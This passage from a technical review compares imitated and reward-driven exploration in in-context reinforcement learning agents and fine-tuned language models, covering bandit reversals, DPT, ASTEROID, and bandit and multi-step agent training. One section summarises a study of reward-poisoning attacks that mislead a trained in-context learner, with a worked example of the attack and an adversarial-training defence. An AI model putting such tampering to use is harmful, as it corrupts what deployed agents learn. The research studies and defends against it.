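Robustness here means how well an agent performs when the noise, the number of rounds or the pattern of rewards changes but the task is otherwise familiar. Generality means how well it performs on a new kind of task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes after training only on searching dark rooms. A new goal cell in Dark Room is a milder test than either, because the grid and the rules stay the same and most of the other cells were training goals. Much of the published evidence comes from these milder tests. The few experiments that compare imitated with outcome-driven exploration usually also change several other things.

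### When the good arms change places

The most direct comparison of robustness comes from the test in which Laskin and colleagues reversed the 95 per cent bias of a ten-armed, 100-pull bandit from odd to even arms. Besides AD, they tested RL² and Expert Distillation. They scaled each average reward r so that random play scores 0 and UCB scores 1:

score = (r − r_random) / (r_UCB − r_random)

AD and RL² both learned reliably on bandits with the bias seen in training. When the bias was reversed, AD still scored close to UCB, but RL² no longer learned. Expert Distillation did poorly in both settings, so imitation alone does not make an agent robust. Replacing the recurrent network in RL² with a transformer generally did not help, so the type of network is unlikely to explain the difference between AD and RL².

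A likelier explanation is that UCB treats all arms alike. If the labels on two arms were swapped, UCB would swap its pulls of those arms and change nothing else. Training on returns, in contrast, favours an agent that exploits the training games' bias towards odd arms. If each game has exactly one good arm, then before the first pull each of the five odd arms has a 19 per cent chance of being the good one, and each even arm has a 1 per cent chance. Starting with the odd arms is therefore the right strategy for the training games, and training strengthens it because it usually finds the good arm sooner.

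How much it costs after the reversal depends on the noise. Let the good arm give a reward with probability p and every other arm with probability 1 − p. An agent with accurate beliefs about the training games will rate an odd arm above an untried even arm as long as

19 · ((1 − p) / p)ⁿ > 1

where n is the number of failures minus the number of rewards on that odd arm. With p = 0.9, the agent drops a bad odd arm once n reaches 2, which takes 2.5 pulls on average, or 12 to 13 pulls for all five. With p = 0.6, n has to reach 8, and that takes 40 pulls per arm. Ruling out five bad arms would take about 200 pulls, twice the length of the game. So even an agent that had learned the training games perfectly, and always pulled the arm most likely to be good, could spend a whole reversed game on the wrong arms.

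An ideal DPT should have the same weakness, because 95 per cent of its labels would name an odd arm. The regret bound from Lee and colleagues includes a factor for tasks that are more common in use than in training, which here would be 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. AD avoids this weakness because UCB's next pull depends only on the record in the context, so knowing which arms are usually good does not help to predict it. If this is right, the weakness depends on whether learning the bias helps the network meet its training objective, and in that respect DPT resembles RL² more than it resembles AD.

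Laskin and colleagues did not test this explanation, though doing so would be fairly easy. One could train AD on histories from a Thompson sampler that has the 19-to-1 odds built in. If AD then failed after the reversal, its earlier robustness must have come from UCB. One could also shuffle the arm numbers in every training game for RL², so that it has no bias to learn.

### The Dark tasks and unequal budgets

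The agreement between AD and RL² on the Dark tasks provides little evidence about robustness, because Laskin and colleagues drew the test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In Watermaze, a 3D maze with a hidden platform, AD's return was within 13 per cent of RL²'s. Laskin and colleagues used RL² as an approximate upper limit for AD because RL² could act in the environment during training, and did so for a billion steps.

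AD's transformer took no steps of its own, but the source algorithm that produced its data took about 205 million in the experiment with a single A3C actor. Whether AD requires fewer new steps than an alternative method therefore depends on whether the learning histories already exist.

Lee and colleagues got a less favourable result for RL². They trained agents on 80 of the 100 possible goals in their version of Dark Room and tested them on the other 20, with 100 steps per episode. DPT solved the new tasks faster than AD on average and ended with a higher return than RL². The two papers tested RL² under very different conditions.

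| | Laskin and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps for RL² | 1 billion | Not stated |
| Episodes per training trial | 10 in the Dark tasks, 30 in Watermaze | 4 |
| Size of the network's hidden layer | 256 units | 32 units |
| Result for RL² | Level with AD in the Dark tasks, ahead in Watermaze | Behind DPT |

Lee and colleagues measured RL² after four episodes and let the other agents continue for 40, but four episodes should be enough. The agent starts in a corner of a 10 × 10 grid, and a path that snakes back and forth visits all 100 cells in 99 moves. An ideal agent could therefore find any goal in the first episode and walk straight to it in the second. RL²'s shortfall more likely reflects how long it trained, how small its network was, or how hard it is to discover a systematic search from rewards.

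AD was also at a disadvantage because its context held only 100 steps, exactly one episode. Laskin and colleagues found that near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context.

AD, DPT and RL² all performed about as well on the new goals as on the training goals. Since none of them had trouble generalising to an unfamiliar cell, the ranking reflects how well each method learned to search the room.

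Other tests from the same paper go somewhat further. In one, the goal is always in the same corner, but the program shuffles which action moves the agent in which direction. The five actions can be arranged in 120 ways. On 20 arrangements that DPT had not seen in training, it inferred the best policy every time from 100 recorded steps and earned the maximum return of 83. When it had to gather its own experience, it became nearly optimal within one episode. In another test, DPT combined demonstrations of two other tasks to find a path to a new goal. Both results show flexible use of the context, although the new tasks still closely resemble the training tasks.

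### Changing the objective while keeping the data

Lee and colleagues compared training signals more fairly by holding the data fixed. They trained DPT on records from PPO agents, the same kind of data that AD used, with the finished agents' actions as labels. They trained AD to predict the source agent's actions 100 episodes ahead, which gave better results than shorter jumps. DPT still beat AD, so predicting the finished policy worked better than predicting a somewhat improved version of the learner.

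Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) made the change more systematically in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*. They kept AD's transformer almost unchanged but replaced the part that predicts the next action with one that estimates each action's future reward, and trained the model on recorded histories with a loss based on Q-learning. Across more than 150 datasets, reinforcement-learning objectives improved performance over AD by about 30 per cent on average.

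A small example shows why rewards in the loss can help. Suppose a recorded agent turns left at a junction nine times and finds nothing, but turns right once and reaches the goal. AD learns to turn left with probability 0.9. A network that estimates values learns that turning right is better and always turns right.

The discrete datasets came from Dark Room and Key-to-Door grids of various sizes. Tarasov and colleagues varied the number of training goals and recorded either one or five histories for each. They also split the histories into early, middle and late thirds to test the effect of including only part of the learning process. Their main measure was the area under the curve of returns over 100 test episodes, divided by an expert's area, so an agent scores well only if it learns quickly and then keeps performing well.

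The gain over AD on goals not used in training depended on the type of value learning. Plain Q-learning with a neural network (DQN) scored 16.6 per cent higher than AD, implicit Q-learning (IQL) 23.7 per cent higher and conservative Q-learning (CQL) 28.8 per cent higher. The three methods performed about the same on the training goals.

The problem that CQL addresses is that a network can overestimate the value of actions that rarely occur in the data, and no new experience corrects the mistake. In its usual form, CQL adds a penalty to the loss,

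log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)

where a_data is the action in the record. This is the same as

− log [ exp Q(s, a_data) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ]

which is the behaviour-cloning loss with action probabilities calculated from the Q-values. The best method in the discrete tasks therefore combined value learning with imitation. The version of IQL in these tasks also included the CQL term. The results favour adding rewards to the training signal, but they don't suggest that imitation is useless.

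However, AD did slightly better than the two conservative methods in the 9 × 9 Dark Room when there were only 20 or 40 training goals with one history each. In the 19 × 19 room, plain DQN beat both conservative methods. AD generally needed several histories per goal to do well, so its disadvantage depends partly on how much data it has.

The methods compared also differed in more than their loss. The value-based networks received the current step number and a marker for the end of each episode as extra inputs. They always took the action with the highest estimated value, so any exploration had to come from changes in those estimates as the context filled. However, Tarasov and colleagues tuned the value-based methods much less than AD, so equal tuning might have widened the gap.

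The study shows that an agent can use recorded rewards to improve on its source without exploring during training. It does not test outcome-driven exploration, because the rewards in the loss went to the agents that produced the histories, and the transformer received no reward in training for its own exploratory actions.

The same paper includes one larger set of tasks, XLand-MiniGrid, whose grid worlds have procedurally generated rules and goals. Reinforcement-learning objectives doubled AD's performance there, which suggests that their advantage persists when tasks differ in more than the location of a goal.

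### Imitating an expert from the agent's own contexts

An agent trained on returns is rewarded for its own actions, and its training data contain the situations those actions lead to. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTEROID, a method that provides such data without rewarding the actions. It combines DPT's expert labels with contexts that the network in training, called the student, produces itself.

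The student first learns to copy expert episodes with no earlier attempts in its context. The program then repeats a cycle in which, on the k-th pass,

1. it draws a task, and the student plays k episodes of it;
2. the expert plays one episode of the same task with full knowledge of it;
3. the student trains to predict the expert's actions, given its own k episodes and the expert's episode so far.

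In the three-door game, the student at first chooses at random in every episode. It learns to use the result of one earlier attempt in the first pass and the results of two in the second. The student never receives a reward for searching, so its exploration is imitated, even though it learned from on-policy contexts.

Contexts from random behaviour become less useful as tasks grow. With five actions there are about 95 trillion possible 20-step sequences, and a random agent produces few of the ones a competent agent would. For instance, a simulated four-legged robot that moves its joints at random may never get near the goal, so its records contain almost no useful evidence about where the goal is. In Poddar and colleagues' navigation task with such a robot, DPT and RL² both had success rates close to zero, so the task is hard for both kinds of training. ASTEROID achieved a high success rate.

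Poddar and colleagues also prove bounds on how far an agent can fall short of posterior sampling over K episodes. If ε is the student's average error on its own histories, the shortfall grows no faster than εK. The shortfall can grow as εK² for a network whose training error on a fixed set of contexts is also ε.

The square comes from errors that spread. Suppose that in each episode the agent has a chance ε of making a mistake that takes its context outside the training data, and that every episode from then on goes badly. A mistake in the first episode spoils K episodes, one in the second spoils K − 1, and so on, which for small ε adds up to about

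ε · (K + (K − 1) + … + 1) = εK(K + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.01 and K = 20, the bound is 2.1 lost episodes. If the student has trained on the contexts that its own mistakes produce, each mistake loses only the current episode, and the bound falls to εK = 0.2. Both are worst cases, and the smaller bound assumes that training makes the error small on the student's own histories.

The experiments covered eleven environments, including grids, object search in simulated homes and robot manipulation. With the same number of episodes for exploration, ASTEROID earned about twice the return of the other methods. In procedurally generated mazes where the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, ASTEROID succeeded more often than behaviour cloning and took about half as long. ASTEROID succeeded about 92 per cent of the time when a robot had to find and lift a cube using only touch and a memory of its past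 actions.

On the simulated manipulation tasks, ASTEROID used up to about 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement-learning methods that also had help from privileged information, such as an expert's actions. An agent trained purely on returns would need no expert, so a comparison with such an agent should include the resources used to produce the expert. For the real-robot test, the expert came from large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation. ASTEROID raised the success rate in that test by 40 per cent over behaviour cloning, but there were only ten trials.

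Poddar and colleagues also tested a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5, by having it write short programs to control a robot that had to find a peg with a wrist camera and insert it in a hole. The model succeeded in about 50 per cent of attempts, compared with about 78 per cent for ASTEROID. They conclude that frontier models lack the ability to explore from context. This is doubtful, because most of the gap was present even when the task required no exploration. With a full view of the scene, the model succeeded 65 per cent of the time and ASTEROID's expert 90 per cent. Restricting the view therefore lowered the model's success rate by about 15 points, while ASTEROID's student was about 12 points below its expert.

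Like DPT, ASTEROID does not teach actions that only provide information, such as reading the sign in the ten-door game. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further training for such actions. On-policy contexts prepare a student for the results of its own search, but the expert's labels still determine what it can search for.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

An imitator can learn to take actions that only gather information if the agent it imitates takes them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* with recordings of an expert experimenter. Their environment has five variables, A to E, whose causal links change in every episode. The agent first gets five steps to set variables to chosen values and observe the effects on the others. It then receives a target variable and earns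 a reward for making that variable's value as high as possible.

The expert set each variable once, worked out how the variables were linked, and then chose the best intervention. A transformer learned by behaviour cloning to predict the expert's actions and took no actions of its own during training. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E.

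The imitator earned nearly the best possible reward in these tests. Lampinen and colleagues checked whether simpler rules could explain this result. One rule repeats whichever action gave the highest value of the target during the experiments. Another picks the action that changed the target most and reverses it if the change was negative. Two more use only correlations between variables. The imitator's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of these rules. Agents trained on linear causal effects could also handle nonlinear ones.

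A second experiment changed what the agent had to investigate. Each episode had ten variables, and the input marked the five that were relevant. There are 252 possible sets of five, and the researchers kept some of them out of the training data. The imitator quickly learned to set each relevant variable once and leave the others alone, including for sets it had never encountered.

These are stronger tests of generality than a new goal cell, because using the evidence correctly depends on a relationship that was absent from training. But the experimental routine is simple. In the first environment it is nearly a fixed sequence, and in the second the input specifies which variables to test. The imitator did not have to discover that experimenting is worthwhile or decide when to stop. It also had unlimited training data, with no repeated episodes.

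The causal tests compared the imitator with simple rules rather than with an agent trained on returns, so they don't show whether imitation or training on returns generalises better. They do show that an agent can learn a transferable way of experimenting without acting in its training tasks. Unlike the expert that provided DPT's labels, Lampinen and colleagues' expert did not know the answer in advance, so the transformer learned to predict the expert's experiments too.

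### Tampered rewards

An agent that learns from rewards in its context can be misled if those rewards are altered. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies an attacker who alters the rewards that a trained DPT observes. At each step, the agent sees the attacker's reward instead of the true one with probability ε. In the basic bandit version, the attacker adds a fixed, arm-specific amount to the reward.

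Suppose the better of two arms has a mean of 0.8 and the other 0.5, and the attacker subtracts 1.2 from 30 per cent of the rewards from the better arm. The average that the agent observes for that arm is

0.8 − 0.3 · 1.2 = 0.44

Any method that compares averages will eventually settle on the worse arm and lose 0.3 per round. More pulls only make the false average more precise. But the attack is still visible in the observed rewards. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, most observed rewards cluster around 0.8 and a smaller group clusters around −0.4. The median of all observed rewards is about 0.63, which is still above 0.5.

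Sasnauskas and colleagues trained DPT to use such signs. After ordinary pretraining, DPT acts in many tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn by reinforcement learning to lower DPT's true reward, with a penalty for changing the rewards too much, while DPT learns to predict the correct action from the corrupted contexts. They adapt to each other over many rounds.

Against a learned attacker, the resulting agent significantly outperformed standard bandit algorithms, including some designed to resist corrupted rewards. The benefit carried over to attackers that adapt to the agent's behaviour and to tasks with several states. The extra training uses the same loss function as DPT's original training, so the gain comes from the contexts, which are produced by the agent's own actions and contain the kind of corruption it will face.

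The result does not show whether imitated or outcome-driven exploration is more vulnerable. RL² also reads its rewards from the context, so the same attack could mislead it. An agent trained on true returns but given tampered observations might learn a similar defence.

### What accounts for the differences

The effect of the training signal is clearest when the data stay the same. With similar PPO data, training on labels from finished policies worked better than training on the learner's later actions, and losses that include rewards outperformed AD on most of Tarasov and colleagues' datasets. The signal also explains why, in the ten-door game, an agent trained on returns can learn to read the sign and DPT cannot.

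AD's robustness on the reversed bandit probably came from its source, UCB. Dependence on the source can also hurt, as it did for Expert Distillation, whose source never had to search. Lampinen and colleagues' imitator succeeded because its source was good at experimenting.

Data coverage explains much of ASTEROID's advantage over DPT. Both train on expert actions with the same loss, but ASTEROID's training contexts are more like those the agent meets in use. Coverage also matters when judging RL², which has always trained on its own experience. If an agent trained on returns recovers well from its mistakes, it may be because it made similar ones in training, and an imitator trained with on-policy contexts can gain the same benefit.

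Differences in compute and network size probably explain much of the contrast in RL²'s results on the Dark tasks, so these results are weak evidence about outcome-driven exploration in general.

Researchers have paid less attention to the horizon than to rewards and goals. An agent trained only on one-round versions of the ten-door game would not read the sign in a 20-round game, so it would earn 3.5 fewer rewards on average even if it otherwise searched perfectly. An agent that imitates UCB or Thompson sampling would not depend on the training horizon in this way, but it could fail when the game becomes too long to fit in its context.

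There is even less evidence on generality. AdA showed that training on returns over a huge range of tasks can produce rapid adaptation, and the XLand-MiniGrid result shows that recorded rewards help on a varied set of tasks. Neither compares imitated with outcome-driven exploration. Such a comparison would need many tasks, with whole families held out for testing, the same network for every method, and a step budget that includes the steps taken by experts and source algorithms.

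## Language models taught to explore by imitation or by reward

Language models allow a cleaner comparison of imitation and reward than the small agents do. Researchers can fine-tune (further train) one copy of a pretrained model to predict UCB's choices and another on the rewards it earns, then test both on the same bandits. But the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of human text, including accounts of people trying things out and explanations of UCB itself. Both copies start with exploration habits learned from this text, so neither shows what its fine-tuning alone would have taught it.

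### Habits from pretraining

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how much the names of the arms matter. Their bandits had three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and they scaled regret so that always pulling the best arm scores 0 and always pulling the worst scores 1. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B (2025) scored 0.16 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026) scored 0.15, close to UCB1's 0.15, while OLMo 3.1 32B (2025) did worse, at 0.29. When they named the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", regret rose to 0.79 for Qwen3 and OLMo and to 0.27 for Gemini. These rewards had no noise, so pulling each arm once would have been enough to identify the best one.

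The models also explored more when every reward was lowered by 100, to −25, −50 and −75, even though the differences between the arms stayed the same.

Exploration differs even between models from the same family. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (2024) pulled the arm with the best average so far. Over the first 50 pulls, the 3B model did so 86 per cent of the time and the 7B model 49 per cent.

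A model may also describe a good strategy without following it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma 2 27B (2024) to write out UCB, calculate its values and act on them. The calculations identified the right arm in 87 per cent of answers. In those answers, the model chose the best arm it had already tried 58 per cent of the time and the arm UCB would pick only 21 per cent of the time. These two choices can differ only while some arm is still untried, so most of the errors were failures to try a new arm.

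### Copying UCB into a language model

*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to correct such habits by imitation. It fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) to predict UCB's next pull from a written history, which is Algorithm Distillation (AD) applied to a pretrained model. Before fine-tuning, Flash hardly improved with experience. On bandits with yes-or-no rewards, its share of pulls on the best arm was 9.3 per cent after 100 pulls and 10.7 per cent after 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 32.7 to 65.0 per cent.

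Nie and colleagues scored each method by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods in which it earned significantly more. Fine-tuning raised Flash's win rate from 27.7 to 65.6 per cent. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) reached 60.0 per cent at best without fine-tuning, and UCB reached 90.6 per cent. Some of the skill carried over to harder problems. A Flash model fine-tuned on easy five-armed bandits won 48.4 per cent of comparisons on hard 20-armed ones, while the original model won 34.0 per cent.

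In a film recommendation task, the fine-tuned model's win rate was 28.6 per cent when the prompt gave just the plain history, and 89.3 per cent when it also gave UCB's reward estimate and exploration bonus for every film. The second prompt contains most of the exploration rule, since the model only has to add the two numbers for each film and pick the largest total.

UCB is a fixed rule, so a model that predicts its choices from the whole history is cloning that rule. Nie and colleagues nevertheless distinguish their method from behaviour cloning because the recorded behaviour improves over time.

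Schmied and colleagues later fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 32,000 UCB runs of 50 pulls each. One version of the data contained only UCB's actions, and the other also included the reasoning behind them. Training on either version gave regret close to UCB's, so the model could copy UCB without copying its calculations. Written reasoning mattered much more when they trained Gemma 2 2B on rewards. Without it, the trained model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned before acting. Training on rewards can only reinforce the model's own attempts, and reasoning probably makes those attempts better and more varied.

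### One model, four kinds of training

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B. Each bandit had five arms, and training games lasted 50 pulls. Before every pull, the model received each arm's pull count and average reward. It then wrote its reasoning and named an arm. The researchers used four kinds of training.

| Training | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 32,000 choices by UCB, each with the calculation written out |
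| Bandit reward | The reward from each of its own pulls |
| Strategic reward | How good the chosen arm truly is, regardless of luck |
| Algorithmic reward | 1 if its choice matches UCB's, otherwise 0 |

With μ(a) for the true mean of the chosen arm, the strategic reward is

r = (μ(a) − μₘᵢₙ) / (μₘₐₓ − μₘᵢₙ)

The training program has the arms' true means but never gives them to the model. Pulling a good arm earns the same strategic reward whatever the outcome of that pull, which makes sound choices easier to identify.

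Under the bandit and strategic rewards, a reward that arrives k pulls later counts for 0.95ᵏ of its value, or 0.36 after 20 pulls. Training therefore gives little weight to exploration whose benefits come late, which may have made these models greedier than they should be in a 300-pull game.

### Better averages, abandoned arms

The main tests lasted 300 pulls, six times as long as the training games. The table shows the 7B models trained and tested on bandits with normally distributed rewards. A policy has abandoned the best arm by pull 50 if it never pulls that arm again from then on. The counts come from the paper's percentages.

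| Policy | Average reward over 300 pulls | Share of pulls on best arm | Abandoned by pull 50 (of 64 games) | Abandoned by pull 150 (of 64 games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.79 | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.05 | 81% | 4 | 4 |
| Bandit reward | 1.01 | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 81% | 2 | 4 |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 86% | 5 | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 2 | 3 |
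| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 16 | 16 |

All four kinds of training brought the model to about UCB's level. The gain in average reward amounts to 66 to 78 less regret over 300 pulls than the original model had. But each trained model gave up on the best arm in a few games, which the original never did. Chen and colleagues conclude that training produced more sophisticated but greedier behaviour.

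The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the counts are so small. The model trained on the bandit reward abandoned the best arm no more often than UCB did. The original model's lack of failures doesn't mean that it explored well. Epsilon-greedy also had no failures in these tests, because it never stops making random pulls. With five arms and ε at 0.1, each arm has a 2 per cent chance of a random pull in every round, so the chance of never pulling a given arm from pull 50 to pull 300 is below 1 per cent. The original 7B model also kept pulling worse-looking arms to the end, and lost a lot of reward as a result.

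Results for the 3B model are partly the opposite. Before fine-tuning, it abandoned the best arm by pull 150 in 8 of 64 games. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 6 games, the bandit reward to 5 and the strategic reward to 1, but the algorithmic reward increased it to 11. The effect of training on abandonment therefore depends on how the model explored beforehand.

The smaller model also benefited much more from a teacher. Its average reward rose from 0.43 to 1.04 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.95 with the algorithmic reward, but only to 0.69 with the bandit reward and 0.75 with the strategic one. Duan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016, when a network learned by imitation a strategy that it had failed to find through reinforcement learning.

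### Longer games and unfamiliar rewards

The 300-pull test requires less memory than a longer game did for AD, because the prompt contains totals instead of the full history and stays about the same length. Even so, the supervised model's calculation errors jumped at pull 51, the first pull beyond the length of its training games.

Chen and colleagues also moved models between bandits with normally distributed rewards and bandits with rewards of either 1 or 0. They report that reinforcement learning transferred more reliably than supervised fine-tuning, though this holds mainly for the algorithmic reward. Models trained on the bandit or strategic reward transferred less well and varied more in their worst results.

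When the supervised model had trained only on rewards of 0 and 1, it often made mistakes in sums with negative numbers and then ignored its own results. In one set of bandits, it did not choose the arm with the highest value it had calculated in 78 per cent of cases. Lowering the average reward by 1, which made negative rewards more common, raised this rate to 89 per cent, and raising the average by 1 reduced it to 44 per cent. The failure was mostly one of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about whether imitated exploration is fragile in general.

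All the trained models transferred poorly to bandits where more noise made the best arm harder to identify, though the model trained on the bandit reward did slightly better than the others. With ten arms instead of five, the trained models kept performing well, while the original 7B model settled on poor arms.

### How the copies changed UCB

The model that the algorithmic reward had trained on normally distributed rewards settled on its own version of UCB. With m(a) for an arm's average reward, n(a) for its number of pulls and t for the total number of pulls so far, the two formulas are

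UCB: m(a) + C · √(ln t / n(a))

The model's version: m(a) + C · √(ln(n(a) + 1) / n(a))

The model gave its own version of UCB in 98 per cent of its written reasoning. In UCB, the bonus for an arm grows with each round the arm isn't pulled, but in the model's version it stays the same until the model pulls that arm again.

Suppose the better of two arms averages only 0.2 over its first two pulls, while the other arm settles at 0.8. UCB, which used C = 0.5 in these experiments, returns to the better arm at around pull 70. The model's formula keeps that arm's score at 0.57 for the rest of the game, so the model never returns to it unless the other arm's average falls a long way.

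Another model, trained on arms that give a reward of 1 or 0, learned the formula m(a) + C / √n(a). Slivkins's version of UCB1 has the same form, with √(2 ln T) in place of C, because its bonus is √(2 ln T / n(a)) and T does not change during a game. For a 300-pull game, √(2 ln T) is about 3.4, which is enough to bring UCB1 back to an arm after a few bad pulls. With C at 0.5, the model's bonus would be about seven times smaller.

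The models did not follow their own formulas exactly either. When the model trained on normally distributed rewards departed from its version of UCB, it chose the arm with the best average more than 86 per cent of the time. In one example, it also omitted the square root, which made the bonuses even smaller. Early in training, models wrote the correct UCB formula but often miscalculated it. Chen and colleagues suggest that training then penalized the formula for poor results caused by the arithmetic errors.

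### When the reward is for imitating

Exploration trained with the algorithmic reward is hard to classify as imitated or outcome-driven. The model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own choices, but the reward for trying an uncertain arm is 1 if UCB would have tried it and 0 if not, regardless of the outcome of the pull. Chen and colleagues also set the weight on later rewards to zero, so a pull earned no credit for information that became useful later.

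The exploration learned from this reward is therefore best classed as imitated. The usual definition of imitation excludes rewards for the model's own exploratory acts, but here the model receives those rewards for agreeing with a teacher. The bandit's own rewards influence the result only because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest regret, as they also did for the supervised models.

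This method still differs from supervised fine-tuning in what it does to rare choices. Let P be the probability that the model gives to UCB's arm. For a model that names an arm directly, the two methods push the weights in these directions:

Supervised fine-tuning: ∇ log P

Algorithmic reward, on average: ∇P = P · ∇ log P

If the model gives UCB's exploratory choice a probability of 0.01, the algorithmic reward's push toward that choice is a hundred times weaker, because the model rarely makes it and so rarely receives the reward.

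The algorithmic reward also encourages a model to guess. Over the first 50 pulls, UCB chose the arm with the best average 83 per cent of the time. If a model cannot predict when UCB will choose another arm, supervised fine-tuning would teach it to leave a probability of 0.17 on the other arms, so it would still explore sometimes. Under the algorithmic reward, always choosing the arm with the best average earns 0.83 per pull, while mixing the choices in UCB's proportions earns at most 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72, so training would push the same model to stop exploring. This may partly explain why the algorithmic reward produced the most abandoned arms in both model sizes.

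### When rewards increase exploration

Schmied and colleagues found that training on rewards can make a language model explore more. On a bandit with ten arms and 50 pulls, Gemma 2 2B tried only 40 per cent of the arms before this training, and the 9B and 27B versions tried 65 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the bandit's rewards increased the 2B model's coverage by 12 per cent, after an initial fall, and lowered its regret.

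The models started with different habits, which seems to explain why this result looks inconsistent with *When Greedy Wins*. Gemma 2 2B tried too few arms, so trying more of them increased its reward. Qwen 2.5 7B wasted many pulls on arms that were probably worse, given the rewards it had already received, and it explored less and less as training went on. Qwen 2.5 3B started out greedy, then explored more early in training and less later. Training on returns seems to have corrected whichever habit most reduced each model's reward.

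Schmied and colleagues got a larger effect by adding 1 to the reward whenever the model tried an arm for the first time. Coverage rose from 50 to 70 per cent and regret fell further. As with DREAM, the added reward is for exploration itself, so the result does not show that exploring helped in the task.

When the program pulled every arm once before the model made any choices, Gemma 2 27B came close to UCB without fine-tuning. It could already use information about the arms well, and its main weakness was failing to collect it.

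### Tasks with many steps

Bandits leave out most of what makes exploration hard in practice, such as needing several steps to reach useful information. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B (2025) on longer tasks with a method close to RL². The model gets up to three attempts at each task, writes a reflection after each failure and keeps a record of earlier attempts in its context. Success on a later attempt also counts towards the return for earlier ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt.

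The table compares this method, LaMer, with the strongest method that uses ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. Both used the same number of attempts for each training update.

| Task | Solved on first attempt: single-attempt training | Solved on first attempt: LaMer | Solved within three: single-attempt training | Solved within three: LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
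| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected from an agent that gives up some early success to gain information. Sokoban has no hidden information, and LaMer lost nothing on the first attempt there. It still gained almost 12 points by the third, so part of its advantage must come from learning from mistakes rather than from exploring.

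The measurements suggest that the model already explored to some extent before this training, although the paper's title describes the training as inducing exploration. The original model produced the most varied sequences of actions. Single-attempt training removed much of that variety, and LaMer preserved more of it. Pretraining may have supplied the varied behaviour, and training across attempts may have kept the useful parts.

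LaMer also generalised better than ordinary reinforcement learning to types of household task it had not trained on. It succeeded in 81 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning, and in 50 per cent of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36 per cent.

Work from 2026 has mostly varied the reward. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward from the last episode as the objective, so agents are not penalized for poor results while exploring in earlier episodes. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained only to complete tasks often stop exploring early or keep returning to familiar places. To address this, the paper alternates ordinary training with episodes that have no task, where the agent is given a reward equal to the fraction it discovers of a list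 of places, objects and possible actions. This improved exploration and later task performance in models from 2024 and 2025.

None of this settles how imitation and reward compare on long tasks. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, did not train a model to imitate a good explorer. Lampinen and colleagues showed that imitation can teach a small agent to experiment, but no one seems to have tested both kinds of training on the same language model yet.

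### How well newer models explore

Much of the evidence that language models explore badly comes from small or old models. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse than simple explore-then-exploit programs on several interactive tasks. The paper's detailed example is Qwen 2.5 7B, which often found a good spot early in a search and used most of its remaining budget nearby.

The strongest recent counterexample is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and goals by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. A model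 that explored at random or kept repeating one action could hardly achieve these results.

Scores on this test also depend on what the model can remember. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with that harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). In one game, Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Some apparent failures to explore may therefore be failures of memory, as when AD's copies of UCB lost their early pulls and started testing the arms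 again.

Language models that succeed in unfamiliar games may still explore poorly when measurements are noisy. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed budget for simulated laboratory tests, in which a candidate could get a high reading by luck. Three of the models spent most of the budget retesting candidates they had already found. On a computer-generated set of candidates, another model trusted single readings too much, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple program. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, which suggests that they had trouble thinking of new options.

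Astra's results don't show which kind of training taught it to explore. It may have learned from human text, demonstrations, rewards for completing tasks or some combination of these. In its launch announcement, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

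## What each kind of exploration shows about drives

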